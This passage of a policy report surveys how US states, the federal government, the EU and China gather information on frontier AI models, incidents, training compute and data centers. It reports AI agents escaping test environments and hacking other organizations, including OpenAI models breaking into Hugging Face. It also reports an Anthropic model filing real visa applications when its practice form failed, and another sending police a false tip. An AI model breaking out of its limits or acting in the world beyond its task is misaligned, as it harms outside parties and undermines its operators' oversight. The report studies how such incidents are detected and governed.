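John Bailey reached a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He also values that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

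Both assessments came out before California was due to publish any incident figures, so they are better evidence about the law's design than about its results. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical. It points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case supports this criticism and shows that the duty to report is too narrow.

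LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom responded to the hacks on 18 September 2026 by ordering state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The agencies' recommendations came out two months later. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, widen incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from his office. Independent experts would test models at every stage, including during training. Testing during training would require the state to know about a run before it ended, which SB 53 does not ensure. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to the plan.

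### The federal attempt to override state laws

Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration wants to pre-empt most state regulation of AI. *Executive Order 14365*, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of speech. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

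The order also required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, within 90 days of Commerce's findings, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could have brought back part of what the administration revoked in January 2025, but the order does not say what companies would have to report. The FCC's authority to adopt one is also doubtful, because an agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers concern communications by wire and radio. No FCC standard for AI models appears to be in force.

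The order told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws, but not those on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", other than general permitting reforms. A state law requiring data center owners to register their chips might therefore be safer from pre-emption than one requiring developers to publish safety policies. The exception does not bind the task force, which could still challenge such a register in court.

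An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* explains. Congress can, but it does not appear to have done so. In 2025 the Senate rejected an attempt by Republican senators to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A second attempt also failed. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would replace state rules. Hayden (2026) describes the framework in *Patchwork or Consensus?* as the follow-up to Trump's order.

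The courts do not appear to have ruled on any of the three laws, although Moses wrote in November that the task force was targeting California's. A challenger could argue that a state law violates the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which forbids states from interfering too much with business in other states even where Congress has not acted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law might survive this argument more easily because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no such limit.

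Tech Policy Press found that fewer states may have passed AI laws because of the threat, though the total number of laws had not fallen dramatically. The threat had little effect in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from Trump while the bill was on the governor's desk.

### One national rule or several state laws

In his order, Trump argues that 50 sets of rules would make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and would slow the United States in a race with its adversaries. In July 2026, the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted about 150 AI laws that states had passed. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, writes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on those models.

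A national duty would also help with monitoring compute, because a single agency could ask about clusters in every state and would be better placed to protect secret information about them.

The complaint about a patchwork is weak against these three laws because they use the same threshold and revenue test, and most of their duties match almost word for word. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said New York's law harmonizes with California's. A company that can meet the 72-hour deadline can also meet the 15-day one. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a governance framework that one company designed to satisfy all three states. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois bill and called the approach a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national rule.

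The states reply that the federal government has offered nothing to replace their laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that the measures the states agree on could serve as a model for a federal law. Those measures do not include reporting compute, so a federal law that copied them and pre-empted the rest could stop New York from adding a question about compute to its form.

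All three laws allow a developer to follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the state accepts them as at least as strict. California could then stop receiving the reports, because the federal rule need not give the state a copy. New York requires the developer to send the state office a copy when it files the federal report. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, but the Illinois clause covers the whole Act, so a developer might argue that it no longer has to file for the public list.

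## Federal reporting after the revocation: early access and incident reports in 2026

In June 2026, less than seventeen months after President Trump revoked the 2023 order, his administration began asking AI developers for information again, inviting them to give officials early access to their most capable models. That autumn, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations, a White House task force pressed developers to report such incidents. Neither step has created a clear legal duty for developers, and there is no public sign that officials are using either to collect figures on training compute or clusters.

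### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. His administration had mostly avoided regulating AI, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the shift to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. A first draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access to new models, while industry leaders reportedly wanted 14. Trump called off the signing of that draft in May. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had told him that companies feared it would harm innovation and competitiveness with China, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

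The signed order asks developers to give federal officials access to a model up to 30 days early. Press reports measure this period from the model's public release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, measures it from the model's release to other "trusted partners", organizations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. On this reading, officials could see a model well over a month before the public does.

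The 2023 order used a compute threshold to decide which models it covered, whereas the new one uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Federal agencies had until 1 August to develop the test and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models reach that level. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills might therefore fall outside the definition, however much compute was used to train it.

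A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will pass 10^26 operations, but it cannot run a classified test on its own model. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for a reply and lets officials share test results only "as appropriate", so a developer would struggle to contest the decision.

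Taking part is voluntary. Defense One reported that the order also forbids agencies to require licenses or clearance for AI products, but The Record quotes narrower wording, which says the framework does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licensing scheme. It does not mention reporting or cancel powers Congress granted in other laws, such as those BIS used for its 2024 survey.

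Lawyers expected the order to matter even though it was voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### A framework kept secret

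In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The access framework was close to final by 29 July, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

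The public did not get the answers. On 9 September, 28 organizations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret, but asks for its standards, requirements and structure. The groups warned that smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest AI companies could read it. They also wanted Congress to have it while writing its own AI laws.

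The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the government learns about compute through the framework. Officials who receive a model could easily ask how many operations its training took and where the chips were, but nobody outside the government and the participating companies would know if they did.

The testing seems to have gone ahead. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that officials discussed it at a White House meeting on 12 November and names the NSA and a Commerce Department center as the testers.

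### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, break-ins by AI companies' own models had become a more urgent problem for the administration than hacking by criminals. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and several companies had since disclosed similar incidents. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out about the incidents.

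On 29 September the White House released an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with AI companies, along with a new executive order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord and promised four layers of controls and audits.

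The accord is not legally binding, although Trump has called it "morally binding". It may have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a company that promised audits and then avoided them. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration embraced legal liability in October as a way to enforce AI safety.

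Trump assigned a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let AI companies set up a body to regulate themselves. If he does, companies might report first to an organization they run, and the government might see only what that organization passes on.

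The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Compute monitoring is not listed, though it could come up under the last subject.

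### The demand for incident reports

The task force's first action followed a mistake by an Anthropic model. The company had told the model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

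In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents like this immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". They put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

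The task force issued a statement but no regulation. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026) therefore overstates the statement's legal force by describing it as a mandatory requirement for the whole industry, though it acknowledges that the penalties were unclear. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A company that ignored the task force would probably face political trouble, and perhaps an FTC investigation on other grounds, but no fine for failing to report.

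The day after the October meeting, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify whether or not it harms anyone outside the company, but it does not qualify if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

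The federal definition is much broader than the ones in state law. California decided that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported under its statute, but it appears to fit the federal definition easily. The federal definition is therefore better, but the legal duty to report, within 15 days or 72 hours, comes from state law.

Deadlines would not solve the whole problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew. To shorten that period, the guidance calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did.

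Those logs could help an official check a report, but they concern an agent's behavior and would contain little information about the hardware behind it. A report on an incident during training might reveal that a company was training a particular model, but a developer whose run passed 10^27 operations without an incident would have nothing to report.

### The November proposal on liability

A candid incident report describes what failed and when the company knew, which is what a regulator or an injured party would want to prove. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague reports or none. At its meeting on 12 November, the task force considered offering protection to companies that report incidents.

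Accounts differ on whom the proposal would protect. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, wrote that the task force discussed letting critical infrastructure providers disclose attacks and software flaws without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also shows that Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers was a separate item. The think tank CSIS likewise described a recommendation to help companies hit by AI-driven attacks. According to a summary of CSIS's newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), federal agencies would give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if the companies reported voluntarily and in good faith. But LeMagIT, in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), and Emergent both interpreted the proposal as covering AI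 companies whose own models carry out attacks.

Leniency for a hacked bank would help the government learn more about attacks, while leniency for the developer would reverse October's threats. The first interpretation is better supported because it matches the spokesperson's account and the CSIS summary, but the recommendation may have covered both groups.

Neither version has changed the law. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force had discussed possible approaches but had not adopted a rule or created a new legal protection. Agencies can choose to be lenient, but that would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

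Congress could also write the new arrangements into law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would turn the voluntary access under the June order into a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). DiMolfetta reported in November that a bipartisan bill would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). But some members of a House subcommittee suggested on 2 December that existing law may be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

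### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different kind of disclosure, which would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal has no legal force, but the group published it while the task force was deciding what to ask of developers.

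Of these ideas, this one comes closest to covering work in progress. It also touches on a weakness of compute thresholds. AI systems that write code and run experiments use many chips, but little of that computing may count toward any one model's training total. The European Commission, for example, excludes failed experiments. A company could therefore devote a large cluster to automated research without this appearing in its reported figures.

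Disclosure would reveal this only if companies had to report amounts, such as chip-hours spent on automated research. A description of the tasks AI performs would help officials judge how fast a company might advance, but it would not help them find a cluster or enforce a limit on training.

### What each step tells the government

| Step in 2026 | Legal force for developers | What officials can learn | Compute, clusters or planned runs |
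|---|---|---|---|
| June order and access framework | Voluntary | What a model can do shortly before release | No known question; a developer may reveal a model in progress by asking whether it is covered |
| September accord | A public promise | Possibly the results of outside audits | No known commitment |
| October demand | A warning with no rule or stated penalty | Incidents and the company's response | Only by chance, if an incident happens during a run |
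| October guidance | Voluntary | Incidents, near-misses and their causes | The same |
| November liability proposal | A recommendation to agencies | More about attacks and software flaws | No |
| Proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | How AI contributes to new models | Only if companies had to give amounts |

One could argue that the 2023 duty survived the loss of its legal basis, because the government again learns about the most capable models before the public can use them. Trump himself brought back this oversight, which he had dismissed as a barrier to innovation. Warner welcomed the June order's testing before release but pointed out that the idea came from the order Trump had revoked. The new arrangement is stronger in one respect, because it includes a form of verification that the 2023 duty lacked. The NSA can test a model itself, whereas BIS would have received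 the results of tests that companies ran on their own models.

This is a fair reading of the testing half of the 2023 duty. The other half, which required companies to tell the government who was training what and on which hardware, has not been restored. Under the rule proposed in 2024, BIS would usually have heard of a six-month run on 16,000 chips before it began. Under the June framework, the developer can wait until the model is nearly ready for its first outside users, more than six months later, and may decline to take part. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the access period before release never begins. The framework gives a company that only rents out chips no reason to contact the government.

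The arrangement that replaced the old federal reporting serves a different function and is weaker for monitoring compute. Incident reports are useful for safety but don't make up for the loss. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone investigates them independently. Even a perfect incident system would record only failures, and an authority enforcing a limit on training would also need to know about successful runs.

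The government could restore the missing half of the reporting by building on current efforts. The NSA already has a reason to talk to developers about unfinished models, and Michael's reporting system will need a form. Those talks or that form could cover the size of a planned run and the location of its chips. Companies could refuse to answer while the arrangements are voluntary, but not if BIS asked the same questions under the Defense Production Act.

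## Data-center registers built for energy policy

The federal arrangements of 2026 do not require companies to say where their large clusters are. Energy officials are more likely to find out, because a cluster that can train a frontier model draws enough electricity to affect the grid. The European Union has kept a database of data centers since 2024, Texas passed a law on large electricity users in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey in November 2026. Officials designed all three for energy policy, without considering AI risk.

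### What European operators report

Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires member states to make data centers publish information about their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) added a yearly report to a European database for data centers whose servers, storage and networking equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so the threshold is roughly 400 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would need about 20 years to perform 10^26 operations, so any site suited to a frontier training run is large enough for the database.

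The operator reports the data center's name, owner, municipality, type and opening date. It also reports the rated power of the installed computing equipment, the energy used by the whole site and by that equipment alone, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable energy. It must keep a record of its measurement points and devices for ten years, which would help an inspector check old figures.

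In a colocation data center, customers install their own servers in rented space, but the operator files the report and may collect its customers' figures anonymously. An AI developer that leases a hall this way does not have to be named in these records.

The reports also come long after the activity they cover. Each one is due by 15 May and covers the previous calendar year, so a training run in January 2026 affects a figure due in May 2027. An official could use that figure to check a company's earlier statements but not to intervene in the run.

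The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. National governments can see the individual records for their own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. The Commission, which also receives notices about large models, therefore already holds energy data on many of the sites where companies might train them. The regulation does not expressly bar the AI Office from consulting the data, but its stated purpose is to rate sustainability, and an operator could object if officials used the operator's report to enforce the AI Act.

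### Missing reports and secrecy

The database started slowly. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, most member states did not enforce the 2024 deadlines because they had not yet issued the identification numbers that operators needed in order to report. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators in the first round had incomplete or inaccurate figures. Ireland had not written the directive into national law by spring 2026, and The Journal expected it to miss that year's May deadline too.

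Germany and the Netherlands had national reporting laws with earlier deadlines. Germany's register, created by its Energy Efficiency Act, collects only a small part of the information the EU requires, according to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. The German government suspended its first deadline for three months while it waited for the EU regulation, and lawyers wondered whether operators would have to file twice.

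The Dutch figures give an idea of how much is missing. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government agency that collects the EU data lists 104 data centers of at least 500 kilowatts, while the industry association counted 186 commercial ones at the end of 2025. If the association is right, the official list has at most 56% of them, in a country that started early.

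Secrecy has caused more argument than the gaps. The directive protects trade secrets, but the regulation treats every figure about an individual data center as commercially confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had pushed for this clause. Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that it might violate EU transparency rules. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause.

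Journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested the data in all 27 member states (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026). They then complained to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed sustainability labels for individual data centers. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) says that Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the proposal and that the first labels should appear in 2027. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of each site's actual power and water use. The objection matters even more for monitoring compute, because a 1-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt site can be equally efficient.

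### The American surveys

The United States has no national register of data centers. In 2024 the EIA used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also use a lot of power, but the survey came to a halt, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

The agency moved more cautiously with AI. In March 2026 it launched three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers. The topics included energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics and server metrics (EIA 2026). EIA needed to ask each company about only one site, and no company had to answer. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA explained that it was running the pilots under a general clearance for information requests, which requires answers to be voluntary.

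Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted a mandatory survey. The agency told them it planned one after the pilots ended, by 30 September, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects 1,400 respondents. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the proposal does not say whether they must answer. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must approve the form before the survey can begin later that year.

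The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also generally restricts companies' answers to statistical uses, so the agency could not give their forms to BIS to help enforce a limit on training. The European database is more promising in this respect, although its confidentiality clause has drawn more criticism.

Congress may have added a second source. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that on 1 December Congress passed a bipartisan bill requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which electric utilities already file every year. The utilities sell the power, so the EIA could compare their figures with what the data centers report.

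### Texas and other rules on large loads

Grid operators have reason to ask about planned data centers, because if a utility builds power lines for a project that never opens, other customers may have to pay for them. Texas addressed this in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set standards for new or expanded connections where demand at one site exceeds 75 megawatts, as Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains.

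The commission published a draft rule in March 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the rule's financial obligations as substantial and says it would also require disclosures from data centers. Perkins Coie, which expected a final rule by mid-2026, says a developer would have to pay for studies and prove that it controls its site. Requiring proof of site control and putting money at risk makes a false filing expensive, which most duties to report compute do not do.

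In September, the main grid operator in Texas was checking whether large data centers asking for a connection were ready to build, as part of an audit that Governor Abbott ordered (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). Yet Texas still has no complete list of the data centers it already hosts. *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* (Martin, 2026) reports that state planners who wanted to ask about water use did not know how to reach all the operators.

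Federal grid rules are heading the same way. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the grid, to propose mandatory standards for data centers (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft covered computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has also approved a separate requirement that utilities list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a large-load register.

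### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose one of these registers lists an AI data center that draws 100 megawatts in total. The figure of 1.25 kilowatts per H100 leaves out cooling and networking. If these add 20%, which is an assumption, each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 67,000 chips

At 40% utilization, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^19 operations per second. The time to reach the threshold in the 2023 federal order and the state laws is:

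10^26 ÷ (2.7 × 10^19) ≈ 3.7 × 10^6 seconds, or about 43 days

Newer chips perform more operations with the same power. If the site held Nvidia's GB200 chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts including cooling and performing 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak, it would have 50,000 chips and need about 23 days.

The real uncertainty is wider, because the run takes 15 days with GB200s at 60% utilization but 87 days with H100s at 20%, or 174 if half the site's power goes to other work. The longest estimate is more than eleven times the shortest, and even that range assumes the site holds AI chips and someone trains a model on them.

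Annual energy use is more helpful for ruling sites out. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly 100 gigawatt-hours at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. On the GB200s at 60% utilization, it would take about 37 gigawatt-hours. A site that used less than 37 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 4 megawatts, could not have completed the run alone on either chip. The Commission could use its database to exclude many small European sites this way, though a developer could still spread a run over several of them. Chips more efficient than the GB200 would lower the cutoff.

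The thresholds look very different when converted into chips:

| Record | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | 400 | In force, with incomplete reporting |
| EIA survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | 800 | Proposed |
| NERC grid standards | 50 MW | 33,000 | Submitted to FERC |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | More than 75 MW at one site | 50,000 | Law in force; draft rule published in March |

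The developer with 16,000 H100s in the earlier examples would need about 24 megawatts, too little to meet either of the last two thresholds. The EIA's survey would cover its data center, but the agency would learn about the building's energy use, not about the training run.

### Tracking data centers from outside

Researchers can find some large data centers even if operators don't have to report them. The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images, building permits and company statements in its Frontier Data Centers Hub, which launched with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*).

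AI data centers produce so much heat that much of their cooling equipment stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure them to estimate how much power the site can use. TechSpot reports that the result can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans spin. The researchers also use permits and company statements to learn what the images cannot show. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes one site where Epoch used turbines that looked connected and Elon Musk's posts to infer that 110,000 GB200s were running. Under the assumptions above, that many chips would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven days.

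Epoch's power figures are therefore less exact than a meter reading, but Epoch often has a better idea of which chips a site holds. It also names the site and publishes its estimate, whereas the EU keeps individual records confidential. An official with access to the EU database could compare the two and ask about any large site that appears only in Epoch's data.

The main limitation of Epoch's hub is coverage. In November 2025 Epoch estimated that the hub covered 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group focuses on the biggest sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, and adds planned ones only after construction starts. Some local governments do not publish construction records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published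 method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes the work harder to repeat. The company SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells access to it.

### Whether an ordinary purpose protects a register

A register used to plan power lines should be harder to abolish than one used only to monitor AI companies, and there is some evidence for this. The EIA proposed its survey under the same president who revoked the federal duty to report clusters, and the senators who asked for it come from opposite ends of their parties. In Europe, the companies that objected to the database got its contents kept secret, but the Commission kept collecting the data. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centers, with a consultation open until 14 December (European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026)).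 Standards based on the reports would give officials another reason to keep collecting the data.

Local anger about data centers also helps these registers. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries in November 2026 and called for a moratorium on new data centers. Few people feel as strongly about training compute as about their electricity bills or water supply.

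Cost is a weak argument against the American survey. The EIA expects it to take 12,200 hours a year in total, or just under nine hours and about $830 per respondent. Complying with the BIS rule of 2024 would have taken each company far longer.

But the cryptocurrency survey also had an ordinary energy purpose, and it was still ended. Public support does not ensure that companies answer, either. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of companies replied when a state agency surveyed data centers. The Commission may also be reluctant to impose new burdens, since a leaked draft would keep further green commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). The EU database is only two years old, and no government hostile to it has yet had the chance to close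 it.

The protection might also weaken if officials tried to turn an energy register into an AI register. Operators could reasonably object that who trains which model has nothing to do with electricity. Officials could more easily defend asking about the number and type of AI chips, because the chips largely determine how much power a site needs and the EIA's pilots already asked about servers. The answers would remove much of the error in converting megawatts into training compute, but officials would still need another source to learn what the chips were used for.

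## China's registers of algorithms and AI services

The energy registers in Europe and the United States cover data centers but not the models that companies train in them. China keeps records of both, in separate systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026. Two other agencies monitor the country's computing power. There is no public sign that officials combine the two sets of records.

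### One rule added to another

China built its filing system through a series of rules on particular uses of AI. Since March 2022, companies have had to file algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content, such as the feed of a short-video app, if the service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. The filing is due within ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes this deadline as a sign that officials originally intended a simple registration.

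Rules followed in January 2023 for "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual characters. They also cover companies that supply the technology to others, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer chatbot and once for its business products.

The CAC and six other agencies then issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 repeats the duty to file and to carry out a security assessment, but in practice the CAC set up a second, much stricter procedure beside the first. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise.

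China has continued to add rules. Those on AI that imitates human companionship took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. By the end of October, the CAC had accepted a filing for one such service and several for AI that runs on a phone. Regulators could use existing forms and offices for each new rule.

### From application to filing number

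China now has three procedures:

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis and similar services that can influence the public | Providers of generative AI services open to the public | Providers of applications that call a model already filed |
| Who reviews it | The CAC, through an online system | The provincial office, then the national CAC | The local office |
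| Security report | The company's own assessment | The company's own assessment, followed by official tests | None |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | Not in the CAC's announcement | 1,245 | 955 |

Algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources. Companies describe their algorithm, assess its risks and write a summary for publication. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found in the register's user manual that they also have to list their data sets. The manual does not seem to give the government access to the algorithm's code, although some observers had assumed it would have access.

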